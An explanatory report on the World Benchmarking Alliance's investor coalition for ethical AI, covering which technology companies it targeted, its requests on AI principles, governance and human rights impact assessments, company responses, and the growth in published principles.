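# The World Benchmarking Alliance's investor coalition on ethical AI: which companies it targeted, what it asked and what followed

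## Who is in the coalition, and how did it choose its target companies?

The Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI is a group of civil society organisations and institutional investors (organisations that invest money on behalf of others, such as asset managers and pension funds). It presses large technology companies to publish the ethical principles they follow when they develop, use or buy artificial intelligence, and to show how they apply them. The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), an Amsterdam non-profit that ranks large companies on sustainability and human rights, launched the coalition in September 2022 as the Collective Impact Coalition for Digital Inclusion and still convenes it. By November 2025 the coalition had 64 investors, together managing USD 11.3 trillion, and 14 civil society groups, according to its second progress report, WBA's *Plugging the AI transparency gap*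 (2025).

WBA follows 2,000 public, private and state-owned companies that it considers most able to help or hinder the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The coalition relies on WBA's Digital Inclusion Benchmark, which ranks the 200 digital technology companies in that group, including hardware makers, telecom operators, and software and IT service firms. The benchmark began with 100 companies in 2020 and grew to 150 in 2021 and 200 in 2023. AI is a small part of the benchmark. WBA's *Methodology for the 2026 Digital Inclusion Benchmark* (2024) lists ethical AI as one of 15 digital indicators, which also include cybersecurity and children's rights online. Another 18 indicators cover general conduct, from living wages to lobbying.

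WBA's researchers score companies only on public information and give zero for anything a company doesn't disclose. Companies can comment on a draft and point to public documents that the researchers missed. The benchmark therefore measures disclosure, and a company that keeps careful rules private scores much like one with no rules. Spotify, for example, had published a good deal of research on responsible AI by 2023, but WBA found no consolidated set of public principles, only a mention of internal guidelines that outsiders could not read.

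Shareholders can influence a technology company because they own part of it. They can meet its managers, vote at its annual meeting and put resolutions to the other owners. Investors call the use of this influence stewardship. *Terms of Reference* (2023), from the UN-backed investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), defines the aim of stewardship as long-term value, including the value of the shared economic, social and environmental assets on which returns depend. By that definition, a fund invested across the whole economy has reason to care about harm from AI even if the company responsible loses no money from it. The coalition's founding document, WBA's *Investor Statement on Ethical AI* (2022), also makes the narrower argument that companies that neglect the issue risk their reputation and revenue.

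SHARE's *In the News* gives an example of how investors can use their leverage. SHARE, a Canadian shareholder organisation in the coalition, filed a proposal asking the US health insurer UnitedHealth to report on its use and oversight of AI, then withdrew it once the company agreed to do so. UnitedHealth is not one of the coalition's targets, but the coalition's members can also file such proposals.

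### Leaders and members

Two asset managers, Fidelity International and Boston Common Asset Management, have led the investors from the start. Candriam, another asset manager, merged its separate initiative on facial recognition, which it ran with some 20 other investors, into the coalition in February 2024 and joined the steering committee. Amundi, the largest asset manager in Europe, became the fourth co-lead in 2025. Women at the Table and the Nigerian organisation Paradigm Initiative lead the civil society groups. These groups supply expertise and advocate publicly, while the investors hold most of the discussions with companies.

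Investors join by signing the investor statement. WBA's *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition* says that membership is free and open to any committed body except operating companies. Members range from big fund houses such as Schroders and HSBC Asset Management to religious investors such as Mercy Investment Services. The count of 64 is slightly too high, since the published list includes the Church of England Pensions Board, which it marks as a "former member".

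The asset total needs more caution. It adds up what the members manage, which is a different thing from what they hold in the target companies. The coalition's rules, set out in WBA's *Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI* (2024), bar any investor from claiming to represent the full sum. The published totals also disagree:

- For the launch, World Benchmarking Alliance (2022) gave USD 6.3 trillion in its press release, while WBA's 2025 report gives USD 6.9 trillion.
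- On 24 February 2024, WBA's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024) put the figure at over USD 8.5 trillion. Five days later, *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024) put it at over USD 7.59 trillion.
- PRI (2025), on a page about an award it gave the coalition, credits 64 investors with USD 8.7 trillion. WBA's November 2025 figure for the same number of investors is USD 11.3 trillion.

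Market movements could explain part of this, and so could the treatment of assets that a firm advises on but does not manage, which the 2022 statement included. WBA does not explain the change. The growth from 32 or 33 investors at the launch (WBA has given both numbers) to 64 is stronger evidence that the coalition expanded.

WBA, which convenes the coalition, lost funding in 2025, and 49 of its staff left, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It dissolved its seven subject teams and moved its remaining 85 roles into a new structure. It still finished assessing all 2,000 companies, published the results in January 2026, and named AI among the themes it plans to keep. The investors depend on that research because WBA gives them the data on each company and by default does not join their meetings with companies.

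### From 150 companies to 44

The coalition grew out of a finding in WBA's 2021 benchmark that only 20 of 150 companies (13%) disclosed a commitment to a set of ethical AI principles. WBA wrote to the other 130 in August 2022. The investors then approached a smaller group of companies. WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), the coalition's first progress report, puts the number at 44.

The starting figure is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same report, WBA says that 33 companies had principles in the 2021 benchmark, but another passage gives 33 as the figure at the coalition's launch in 2022. If 33 is right, the pool of companies without principles was 117 when the investors began.

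How did the pool become 44? WBA has described the process only in outline. At the launch it said that the investors would approach relevant companies in their own portfolios. During the first phase, which ran to February 2024, it assigned them lead or supporting roles through an allocation that took account of their preferences. The terms of reference of January 2024 describe the procedure for the second phase in more detail:

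1. An investor signing up names the companies it would like to approach, and says whether it wants to lead or support.
2. The steering committee assigns companies case by case, with a limit of five to seven investors for each.
3. If several investors want to lead on the same company, the committee looks at how much each has invested in it, how far each has already engaged with it, and whether each has the staff to do the work.

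A company seems to have made the list of 44 only if it lacked public principles, at least in most cases, and some member was willing to engage with it, probably because that member held its shares. There is no sign that WBA ranked the 130 by how dangerous their uses of AI were. The 44 are unlikely to be a fair sample of the 130, since investors may well have picked companies where they already had a relationship and expected a hearing. This matters for any later comparison between the companies they approached and those they did not.

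WBA does not appear to have named the 44 companies or broken them down by sector, region or investor. PRI says only that they came from the United States, Europe, Asia and emerging markets, including China. This is partly because members may not reveal which other investors are approaching a company without those investors' permission.

Descriptions of the target group vary. In 2023 WBA wrote that the investors were "focusing on" companies without ethical AI principles, which leaves open whether some targets had them. According to the February 2024 statement, all 44 had lacked them. One passage of the 2023 report gives the number of companies as 41, not 44.

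The list that WBA published in December 2025 does not settle the matter either. It merges the two phases and seems to have gaps, although WBA describes it as covering every company that investors tried to engage. WBA said in 2023 that members had contacted all 19 companies that had newly published principles. By WBA's own figures, Panasonic and Juniper Networks were among those 19, but neither is on the 2025 list.

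### The longer list of the second phase

In February 2024 the coalition announced that it would extend its engagement to all 200 companies in the benchmark. WBA says the number of targets rose from 44 to 81, which is less than half of the 200.

The new list was longer and included companies that already had AI principles, among them several of the best-documented ones, because the investors had decided that companies should also show how they applied their principles. Microsoft had adopted its principles in 2016 and Deutsche Telekom in 2018, and both had earned full marks in WBA's 2023 trial scoring of AI disclosures. WBA presents the German software company SAP as a model of good practice and counts Samsung among the few hardware makers with well-developed principles. "Laggards" is a fair word for most of the companies on the first list but not for this second group, although it includes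 the chipmakers TSMC, Broadcom and SK Hynix, which had still published no core AI principles according to WBA's 2025 report.

WBA divides the companies into three core technology industries and a looser group of firms from neighbouring ones:

| Sector | Companies | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom operators | 20 | Verizon, Deutsche Telekom, Bharti Airtel, América Móvil, MTN |
| Hardware and semiconductors | 20 | Nvidia, Apple, TSMC, Samsung, Nintendo |
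| Software and platforms | 17 | Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta, Alibaba, Tencent |
| Retail, streaming, transport and others | about 20 | eBay, JD.com, Netflix, Airbnb, Uber |

The sectors are loosely defined. WBA places Rogers, a Canadian telecom operator, under entertainment and streaming with Netflix and Spotify. The coalition still set up working groups for the first three sectors, because it reasoned that a chip designer and a social network have different responsibilities for AI.

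Sources differ on how many companies the coalition targeted. PRI gives 80 for the second phase, and WBA gives 81. In the main text of its 2025 report, WBA says that investors had approached 76 companies since 2022, but the annex lists 77. The most likely explanation for the larger figures is that they count every company the coalition meant to reach, including a few that investors never contacted, though WBA does not say so. Of the two smaller figures, 77 is better supported. The annex's names and subtotals both add up to 77, as do the main text's counts of 52 companies that responded in some way and 25 that did not.

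In late 2025 the coalition was not engaging Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, although Foxconn is among the five biggest technology companies by revenue. Telefónica, the third company with full marks in the 2023 trial, is not on the coalition's target list either.

The more serious gap is AI developers that are not publicly traded. The 77 companies do not include OpenAI, Anthropic or ByteDance, the privately held owner of TikTok. The gap arises because the coalition's investors work mainly through listed shares and have no vote at a company whose shares they cannot buy. WBA's own methods allow for private companies, and its 2,000 companies include some. WBA's 2025 report describes AI startups as outside these investors' "direct sphere of influence" and suggests that the investors advise other initiatives on how to approach such firms. The coalition therefore had no direct influence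 over OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies building the most capable AI systems. Anthropic was privately held when WBA published the list of 77 in December 2025. If it went public, the coalition's members could buy its shares and approach it as shareholders, as they do the companies on the list.

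## What did the investors ask companies to do?

In 2022 the investors asked companies only for a public commitment to follow principles for ethical AI. They called this commitment a "first step" in WBA's 2022 investor statement. They did not specify what the principles should contain or ask for proof that companies followed them. They thought disclosure alone would signal that top management took the issue seriously. Lauren Compere of Boston Common said in remarks carried by AIwire (2022) that transparency about AI "starts with having a public ethical or responsible AI policy".

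WBA probably published the statement in April 2022 and reissued it in July after more investors had signed. WBA's 2023 report gives the April date, but the PDF is headed July 2022 and lists participants "as of July 2022".

In their conversations with companies, the investors went further than the statement. Four questions guided the first dialogues:

1. How does the company define AI, and what part does AI play in its business and strategy?
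2. How does it take ethics into account when it develops and deploys AI?
3. How does it govern the ethical side of AI, and who is responsible?
4. Is it considering a public commitment to ethical AI principles, or already preparing one?

Only the fourth question matches the request in the statement. The second and third cover implementation and governance, which became formal requests two years later. None of the four mentions impact assessment.

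The investors also asked several companies whether they required business customers to follow their AI guidelines, and how they had checked the ethics of the AI firms they bought. WBA saw little evidence that companies did either consistently. This was a serious gap because most companies do not build their own AI. WBA cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that 65% buy packaged AI tools or subscribe to them.

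### Four requests instead of one

The investors widened their demands in February 2024. In WBA's 2024 investor statement they asked companies to "implement, demonstrate, and publicly disclose":

1. ethical principles for the AI that the company develops, deploys or buys;
2. strong governance and oversight of AI, from development through to use;
3. the specific tools and programmes that put the principles into practice, including in individual products and services;
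4. processes for assessing the impact of AI, with an emphasis on human rights impact assessments (HRIAs), especially for high-risk uses.

The first request repeated the 2022 request but added AI that a company buys from others. The other three were new as formal requests. In WBA's press release, *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies* (2024), Emilie Goodall of Fidelity International said the coalition had to move from high-level commitments to "more robust demonstration of action and oversight" because AI had developed so fast in the previous year.

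The requests are still broad, perhaps because the new statement was meant to be an umbrella for the investors' collective push. Jan Rydzak, who led WBA's digital work, had described it that way to ESG Investor for *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus*. In July 2026 the statement was still the only one on ethical AI among the latest investor statements on WBA's *Financial institutions* page. Royal London Asset Management, a coalition member, links to it in its *Sustainable and Ethical AI Investor Expectations*.

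### What the investors counted as a good answer

WBA's 2025 report includes the more detailed criteria that investors used in 2024 and 2025. WBA calls them flexible and says they suited some companies better than others, so they are closer to a checklist for meetings than a pass-or-fail test.

The investors wanted each company to publish its ethical AI principles in a document that fits its business and makes a strong commitment. The document should cover accountability, transparency, human intervention and explainability (whether people can understand why a system produced a given result), and link to an account of how the company applies the principles.

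Under the governance criteria, the board of directors should take responsibility for AI and receive training in it, and clear lines of responsibility should run to top executives. The company should have an AI committee of internal and external experts from varied backgrounds, with the power to veto, change or improve new and existing products. The committee should publish its decisions and case studies. Companies will probably find the veto hardest to accept, because it lets the committee stop a product they expect to make money from.

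According to WBA, SAP meets much of this. Its executive board is accountable for AI, supported by a steering committee and an external advisory panel. SAP prohibits some uses of AI and puts every AI project through an ethics assessment. It has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years and declines projects that fall short. WBA doesn't say how many it has declined. That number would be better evidence that the reviewers have real power.

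The criteria for implementation cover risk management and testing. The investors asked companies to manage AI risks in each business unit and across the group, over the whole life of a system. They pointed companies to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, and to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. They also asked for evidence of effective red teaming, in which a team deliberately tries to make a system fail or break its safeguards. The investors wanted companies to use their own experts for this, bring in outside consultants if possible, and work with universities, governments and other companies on shared test data and methods.

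Two telecom operators offer examples of day-to-day implementation. Spark New Zealand trains employees before they can use its generative AI pilots, requires an assessment of AI bought from outside vendors, and runs a dashboard that alerts staff when a model breaks the company's rules on bias. Telstra, in Australia, was concerned about where its data would go, so it delayed using Microsoft's Copilot assistant until the underlying language model ran in the local region.

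The investors adapted their questions to each company. They asked social media and software platforms for case studies and figures showing that their safeguards worked, and asked how the platforms dealt with harm to children and with operations in conflict zones. They also asked who is responsible when a customer modifies a company's model, and whether users can refuse to have their data used for generative AI. The investors used a separate approach for vendors of facial recognition. In a few cases they added questions from the 2025 index of Ranking Digital Rights, a project that compares technology companies' records on users' rights.

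Nearly all of these criteria are about procedure and disclosure. The investors did not name any use of AI that every company should refuse. A company could meet all four requests and still sell a system that many of the investors would consider harmful, as long as it had assessed the harm, acted to reduce it and published a summary.

### Human rights impact assessments

The fourth request draws on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a company should find out how its activities harm people or could harm them, act on what it learns, track whether the action works, and report on it. The whole cycle is called human rights due diligence, and the impact assessment is its starting point. A company carrying one out should:

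1. study the human rights situation in the places where it will sell or use the product, before launch if possible;
2. identify the people whom the product could affect, with special attention to groups already at risk;
3. list the rights at stake;
4. work out how the product, or the customers who use it, could harm those people.

The company should consult the people affected and draw on human rights expertise. If it can't deal with every problem at once, it should start with the most severe.

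A facial recognition system for police affects everyone who walks past the camera, most of whom will never be customers of the company that made it. The rights at stake include privacy, freedom of assembly and protection from discrimination. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) would treat even a small number of false matches as serious because each one could lead to a wrongful arrest, whereas an ordinary business risk assessment might rate them as minor because they cost the seller little.

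WBA's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark 2026 Methodology* (2024) has separate indicators for identifying risks, assessing them and acting on them. The coalition's criteria add that assessments should be regular, involve a range of stakeholders and lead to steps that reduce the risks. The company should also publish a summary of each assessment's scope and recommendations.

WBA's main example of good practice comes from Microsoft. Some shareholders were concerned that government agencies were using Microsoft's products to commit human rights abuses, particularly against Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. They argued that Microsoft's partnerships with those agencies contradicted its policies. Microsoft agreed to an assessment and hired human rights experts at the law firm Foley Hoag to carry it out independently.

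The published version includes the scope, method, detailed findings and recommendations. WBA praises this openness and the use of outside experts, but does not describe the findings or what Microsoft changed as a result. The example is therefore good evidence of what a company can disclose, but it does little to show that disclosure improves conduct.

WBA's statements conflict on whether any major technology company has disclosed the results of its human rights impact assessments. WBA's December 2025 report describes Microsoft as the only platform company to have released detailed findings. A month later, in *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*, WBA wrote that no major technology company had disclosed its results. WBA may have excluded Foley Hoag's assessment of Microsoft from the later count because it covered the company's government business and not AI specifically,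 but this is a guess.

### How WBA scored the answers

In the 2023 benchmark, ethical AI was only part of a wider indicator on research and development. The relevant elements covered principles, human rights and ethics committees, with no marks for implementation or HRIAs. WBA then drafted a separate AI indicator and tried it out in September 2023. It has eight elements worth 0.25 each, for a maximum score of 2. The German chipmaker Infineon, which adopted its principles in 2023, shows how the scoring works:

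| Element | Infineon |
|---|---|
| Has public ethical AI principles for the whole group | Yes |
| Clearly commits to them | No |
| Wrote its own principles | Yes |
| Publishes them in a standalone document | Yes |
| Includes respect for human rights | Yes |
| Has a committee that oversees ethical AI | No |
| Explains how it applies the principles | No |
| Carries out HRIAs focused on AI | Not shown |

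Infineon therefore scores 1.0, or 1.25 if it carried out HRIAs. These answers correct for the headings of the company table in WBA's 2023 report, which seem to be shifted by one column. For example, 24 companies have a "Yes" under the heading for writing their own principles, but the text gives 24 as the number that clearly commit to their principles. Two other columns have the same mismatch. With the headings as printed, Infineon would score 1.25 and appear to have an ethics committee.

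The first five elements all concern the principles themselves, so a company could earn 1.25 out of 2 for a well-drafted document without showing that it had changed anything. Conducting human rights impact assessments earns no more than publishing the principles in a standalone document. WBA had a reason to reward a standalone document, since such commitments are often hard to find in long reports for investors, but the equal weights are hard to defend as a measure of responsible conduct.

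WBA called the indicator preliminary, used much the same elements for a second trial in September 2024, and revised them for 2026. The results summary in WBA's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* puts more weight on practice, including who oversees AI risks, how companies apply their principles over the life of a system, and how they involve outside stakeholders.

### Are published principles worth asking for?

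Spotify is an awkward case for a test that starts from published principles. It had internal guidelines but no public principles, so it failed the coalition's basic request. Yet by 2023 it had published lessons from an assessment of its algorithms' impact, which showed the public more of its work than many companies with principles had. As the trial indicator is worded, a company without public principles can score at most 0.5, for having a committee and conducting human rights impact assessments, because the other six elements depend on the principles. Spotify still had no public principles in January 2026, according to Sustainable Investor's *Global Benchmark Highlights AI's Human Rights Blind Spot*.

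WBA's complaint about Spotify was still fair. Outsiders can't hold a company to rules they can't read, and Spotify also published no data on how well its automated safety tools worked.

The test has a similar problem with Nintendo, which has no standalone AI policy but has said it avoids adding new generative AI tools to its game design, partly because of concerns about privacy and intellectual property. A company that limits its use of a technology may have less need for rules about it, but it gets no credit for this under the test.

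The opposite worry is that principles are vague and easy to adopt. A company can promise fairness and transparency without changing its products, and WBA itself describes AI principles as a "safe" disclosure. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that across a wider group of companies, ethical principles are common but companies are far behind in carrying them out. Related research by Thomson Reuters found that 72% of companies conduct no AI impact assessments, and that fewer than one in ten assess ethical or human rights effects.

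The coalition replies that principles are a starting point for harder questions. In *All you need to know about the Collective Impact Coalition*, WBA calls them a "gateway" and says that companies must also account publicly for how they live up to them. A written commitment can help, as one of the early dialogues shows. A large cloud computing company told investors that it avoided "controversial" uses of AI such as biometrics, while it was buying AI businesses and adding AI to its products. It had no public principles, so it could define "controversial" however it wanted. If it had published a definition, the investors could have asked whether each new product complied.

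This is a reasonable defence of the 2022 request as a first step, but it holds only if someone then asks the harder questions and the company answers them. If a company publishes its principles and then stops replying, investors can quote the principles but still don't know whether anyone follows them.

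## How did the investors press the companies, and which ones answered?

WBA first wrote to the 130 companies without public AI principles, asking them to publish some, and seven replied immediately, according to WBA's launch press release. Small teams of investors then followed up with the 44 target companies.

One investor in each team led the dialogue. The lead contacted the company's investor relations department, wrote a short plan with objectives and questions, arranged the meetings and kept the minutes. The other investors commented on the plan and attended the meetings. In its 2024 terms of reference, WBA lists possible milestones for a dialogue: an introductory meeting, a clear request, a promise from the company to act on it, a conversation with the company's specialists, and a public commitment to principles. In the second phase, leads had until April 2024 to make contact, and the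 dialogues were to run for an initial 12 months.

Whom investors could reach at a company depended a lot on its investor relations staff. According to WBA's 2025 report, some put investors in touch with colleagues who worked on AI, while others kept them away from the human rights team.

The meetings are private, and investors may not publicly attribute anything said in them. This probably makes companies more willing to talk, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the coalition's own account. Leads report to the coalition on each company in writing and during quarterly calls, and members can follow every dialogue on a shared online platform.

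In the second phase, members of the sector working groups could share what they had learned and agree on what to ask next, since companies in the same business tend to give investors the same answers. Outside experts, including the digital rights group Access Now, taught sessions on subjects such as assessing AI's effects on human rights.

Public pressure played a smaller part. The investors issued their two statements, and coalition members spoke at events such as the 2025 AI summit in Paris. Companies that receive several similar requests sometimes cite "engagement fatigue" as a reason not to reply. The coalition therefore tried to avoid duplicating other investor groups' work by giving observer status to four outside organisations, including the Investor Alliance for Human Rights.

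### The facial recognition campaign

Candriam's campaign on facial recognition was older than the coalition. Candriam started it in March 2021, and 50 investors signed its public statement that June, according to Insurance Journal's *50 Investors Urge Ethical Development of Facial Recognition Technology* (2021). The investors wanted companies to assess, disclose and reduce the human rights risks of their facial recognition products, and to remedy any harm.

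Candriam published some examples of good practice from the campaign in September 2022, in *Investor Engagement on Human Rights Risks of Facial Recognition Technology*. Microsoft was one of the first technology companies to stop selling facial recognition to law enforcement, according to Candriam (2022). Motorola built two-factor authentication into its system and said the technology should assist people and not make consequential decisions itself. Thales, which supplies passport control systems, destroyed travellers' data after each crossing.

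Portfolio Adviser reported that software companies had the strongest practices in Candriam's sample. Semiconductor companies showed little interest in how customers might misuse their products, even though they were developing chips specifically for facial recognition. Candriam wondered whether companies feel less responsible the further they are from the end use. Chipmakers later made much the same argument to the coalition about AI in general.

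In WBA's February 2024 press release, Benjamin Chekroun, Candriam's engagement lead, said the campaign was merged into the coalition because responsible investors needed to unite around one strong initiative. He also said the coalition had the resources, expertise and backing to press large technology companies.

### What happened in individual dialogues

Amundi's *2025 Engagement Report* (2026) has the most detailed accounts of the coalition's dialogues. Amundi led the dialogue with five companies in the first phase, one of them jointly, and took on four more in 2024. The report doesn't name them, but its details make some of them identifiable.

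One of Amundi's dialogues, with a North American semiconductor company, went well. In 2022 the company had internal AI principles but had not published them. Amundi asked it to publish them, and it did in late 2023. Amundi then asked for evidence that the company applied them. In 2025 the company said it had completed 105 assessments of AI projects since January and had halted projects when its reviewers advised against them. Amundi may close the dialogue in 2026, though it would still like concrete examples in the company's public reporting.

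A second North American semiconductor company received the same request in 2022. It said in late 2023 that it was preparing to publish its principles, and in 2024 that it hoped to do so in 2025. At its next meeting with Amundi, it reported no substantive progress. Amundi still calls the dialogue constructive because the company tends to publish only what it is confident about. Amundi also says it saw progress at every company in its coalition dialogues, which seems inconsistent with this case.

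A European media platform stopped answering Amundi in 2024. Amundi had asked it to publish its internal policies and explain who oversees AI ethics, and had repeated the request in 2023. The company is almost certainly Spotify, since Amundi refers to the same 2022 report and unpublished algorithm policy that WBA discusses in Spotify's case. In 2025 the company published rules on AI in music, including rules on impersonation and spam, but still no formal AI policy. Amundi plans to keep trying.

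In some dialogues, investors advised companies more than they pressed them. In 2024 investors held a workshop with a European maker of semiconductor equipment, probably ASML, and showed it good examples from other companies. By 2025 the company had an internal ethical AI policy and was considering publishing some or all of it.

### How many companies replied?

By September 2023, 28 companies had responded, according to WBA's 2023 report. That is 64% of the 44 approached, or 68% if the number was 41. Another 11 had not replied or had declined to talk, which leaves five companies unaccounted for, or two using the lower total.

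Between 2022 and the end of November 2025, 52 of 76 companies (68%) responded, but only 31 (41%) agreed to an online meeting. Earlier in 2025, PRI reported 37 replies to letters and 26 active dialogues. Those figures are lower partly because they seem to cover only the second phase.

The number of meetings is a better guide to engagement than the 68% response rate, because WBA counts even a bare acknowledgement as a response. In the annex to its 2025 report, WBA lists Alphabet and Amazon as having responded, but in the main text it says Microsoft was the only large US cloud company to go beyond a "cursory acknowledgment". It also lists the ride-hailing company Grab as having responded, but elsewhere groups it with companies that were "unresponsive or uninterested".

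Response rates varied by sector:

| Sector | Approached | Responded | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware and semiconductors | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Telecom operators | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Software and platforms | 17 | 10 | 59% |
| Retail, streaming, transport and others | about 20 | about 11 | about 55% |

WBA doesn't give figures for the last row, so they are calculated by subtracting the other three sectors from its totals. It says that the 15 telecom operators agreed to discuss their AI practices and that investors brought the 10 software companies "to the table". Some of those discussions can't have been meetings, since the three main sectors add up to 41 responses and only 31 companies met investors.

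The five telecom operators that did not engage were Deutsche Telekom, Bharti Airtel and Jio in India, América Móvil in Mexico, and MTN in South Africa. Some of those outside Europe had answered other investor groups on related subjects, so they weren't refusing to speak to shareholders altogether. Among platform companies, Alibaba and Tencent were more responsive than most of their US competitors. None of the three streaming and entertainment companies replied, and Uber was the only ride-hailing company to keep up a dialogue.

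### The largest companies stayed away

The coalition's biggest failure was that it engaged few of the companies that matter most to AI. In November 2025, Microsoft was the only one of the world's five largest technology companies in active dialogue with the investors, whether WBA measured size by revenue or market value. It shared detailed information and gave investors access to its Chief Responsible AI Officer.

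Amazon, Alphabet, Apple and Meta had a poor record of responding to the investors throughout. WBA groups all four with the US hyperscalers, companies that run cloud computing on a very large scale. Nvidia, which dominates the market for AI chips, was not in dialogue either. Some of the largest companies had ignored the investors for three years, while others had become less willing to talk. WBA says initial conversations in 2024 were productive but did not lead to further progress. It calls the lack of response a major setback.

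WBA doesn't really explain why some companies didn't answer. Other investor coalitions have also struggled to get answers from the largest companies, so this coalition's approach is unlikely to be the whole reason.

A company that ignores investors may still publish a lot about AI. Alphabet has issued reports on responsible AI for years, and Nvidia has a detailed ethical AI policy. TSMC and Broadcom responded to investors but had no public AI principles. A high response rate is therefore weak evidence of openness with the public.

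### Some companies answered only one side

Companies could also deal with WBA directly, by commenting on its research for the benchmark. Most of those that responded to the investors did this too. In the main text of its 2025 report, WBA says that 17 companies responded only to the investors and 19 only to its researchers. The figures in the annex are 18 and 16, and WBA doesn't explain the difference.

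The companies that answered only investors include many chip and equipment makers, such as ASML, Infineon, Micron and TSMC. Those that answered only WBA include Apple, Meta, Nvidia and several telecom operators. The second group's average revenue was about twice the first's, mostly because it includes a few hyperscalers.

WBA thinks some companies are more comfortable discussing business risks confidentially, while others prefer a structured public assessment. That is plausible, but the two kinds of contact aren't quite comparable, because WBA counted feedback on any part of its benchmark research as engagement. A company that engaged with its researchers may have commented on wages or cybersecurity and never mentioned AI.

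### Why companies declined

In the first phase, companies most often objected that AI risks were not material, meaning not important enough to their business to need reporting, or did not apply to them at all. Media and communications companies that build equipment for internet and television access were especially likely to say this. WBA replied that these companies use AI for recommendations, voice control, smart home systems and chatbots, and that some advertise these uses on their websites.

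WBA also disputed the definition of materiality. Under "double materiality", a company should report on issues that affect people, the economy or the environment as well as those that affect its profits. An AI system could then be material because it discriminates against customers, even if the company loses no money from it. But there is no universally accepted standard for what is material, so a company that considers only its finances can reject this argument.

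Chipmakers had a different objection. One told investors that its job was only to make energy-efficient, fast and reliable products for the companies that develop AI. WBA replied that chipmakers make the technology possible, and that Nvidia and Qualcomm, also chipmakers, had adopted detailed AI policies. Chip companies also use AI to design their products, and poor checks on that use could make the products less reliable or expose intellectual property.

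This answer is stronger for chip designers than for companies further up the supply chain. WBA concedes that it can be hard to show how AI ethics is relevant to companies that make manufacturing equipment. It suggests working through trade associations, which could set expectations for what chip companies ask of their customers. The US Semiconductor Industry Association had already published ethical guidelines on surveillance and policing in 2021.

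Many companies said they used AI only in limited ways internally, so they didn't need to make a public commitment. Others, mostly outside the core technology industry, preferred to wait because standards were still at an early stage. WBA accepted that some industries needed a clearer definition of good practice but argued that this was no reason to avoid a conversation.

Nintendo had no AI policy, but it dealt constructively with both the investors and WBA's researchers, so the investors could at least ask it directly about its caution.

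Investors ended some dialogues because they saw AI ethics as a smaller concern at those companies than at others. In 2024 Amundi closed its dialogue with a European satellite operator because the company had a small, largely technical team and AI ethics had little bearing on its business. A North American media company told investors in 2022 that AI ethics was not material, even though it had machine learning teams and used AI in its advertising business. By 2025 it had disclosed some information about how it governs and uses AI. The investors wanted more but closed the dialogue to concentrate on riskier companies.

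### From dialogue to escalation

In its December 2025 report, WBA proposed stronger measures for companies that ignored the coalition or gave only perfunctory answers. Investors would seek commitments from boards of directors, publicly name companies that don't respond, and file shareholder resolutions. They would reserve resolutions for cases where a very influential company discloses little and there is clear evidence of risk or harm.

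Candriam's facial recognition campaign had already planned to decide in April or May 2023 whether to escalate against some companies, according to a timetable on PRI's website.

WBA began naming companies in the December report, which included a table of who had responded. In 2023 it had described the companies that didn't respond only by industry and continent. The table puts little pressure on Alphabet and Amazon, however, because a reader who looks only at the ticks would think both had engaged.

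The coalition does not appear to have approached boards or filed resolutions as a group since then. Amundi published its plans for the coalition's dialogues in June 2026. It wants to collect good practices and push companies for better evidence of risk management, including figures, but mentions no resolutions or votes. Amundi's policy allows both when a company doesn't respond or makes too little progress, and in serious cases Amundi can exclude the company from its actively managed funds.

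Individual members have gone further outside the coalition. At Alphabet's 2025 annual meeting, Zevin Asset Management raised the risks of using AI in conflict zones, according to Pinilla's *Q2 2025 Impact Update* (2025). Amundi voted in 2025 against re-electing directors of a social media company, evidently Meta, after the company ended third-party fact-checking in some places and relaxed its moderation. Amundi had been pressing the company directly and through a separate investor group convened by the ethics council of Sweden's national pension funds. In its next human rights reporting, in late 2025, the company gave more detail about its procedures, including AI safeguards, but left out most of the outcome figures Amundi had requested.

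US rules can limit this kind of pressure. A company that wants to keep a shareholder's proposal off the ballot can ask the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to confirm that they won't recommend action against it. Amazon used this process in 2025 to exclude an investor's proposal for an independent assessment of workers' rights to organise and bargain collectively, according to the investor's *Responsible Investments Report 2025*. The investor kept up the pressure by voting against Amazon's chief executive and opening talks with board committees. The case concerned labour rights, not AI, and there is no sign that the SEC has blocked a proposal from the coalition.

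US rules may still make members wary of acting together. Large shareholders who try to influence control of a company must disclose more, and the law can treat investors who agree to act together as a single shareholder. In a disclaimer published by PRI, WBA says that it doesn't hold shares to influence control, gives no voting recommendations, and leaves each investor to make its own decisions. In its 2025 report, WBA warned that coordinating directly with advocacy campaigns could backfire on shareholders in a hostile regulatory climate, and recommended that investors and campaigns work towards the same goal in parallel.

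## Did companies change, and was the coalition the cause?

More technology companies now publish AI principles than when the coalition began, but few disclose much about how they apply them. The coalition probably prompted some companies to publish, but it is hard to say how many. WBA's main claim, that 19 of the first 44 targets published principles during the campaign, doesn't match its own data.

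### The growth in published principles

In January 2026, WBA reported that 77 of the 200 companies in the benchmark (38%) had public AI principles. WBA's 2025 report gives most of the earlier counts:

| Date | Companies assessed | Companies with public principles |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 14 |
| 2021 | 150 | 20 or 33 |
| Early 2023 | 200 | 44 |
| September 2023 | 200 | 52 |
| September 2024 | 200 | 71 |
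| January 2026 | 200 | 77 |

The benchmark doubled in size between 2020 and 2023, so this comparison follows the 100 companies that WBA assessed from the start. Among them, the number with ethical AI principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021, when Adobe was the only addition, and to 30 in early 2023. WBA's *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour* puts the increase after 2021 at 14 companies instead of 15, and People Matters' *Less than 14% of world's major tech companies deliver on digital inclusion* puts it at 13.

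The two figures for 2021 probably measure different things. The 20 were companies that "commit to" publicly available principles, according to an event notice (World Benchmarking Alliance, 2022), while the 33 had public principles, whether or not they clearly committed to them. The adoption dates in WBA's 2023 report fit this reading, since 31 of the 150 companies had adopted principles by the end of 2021.

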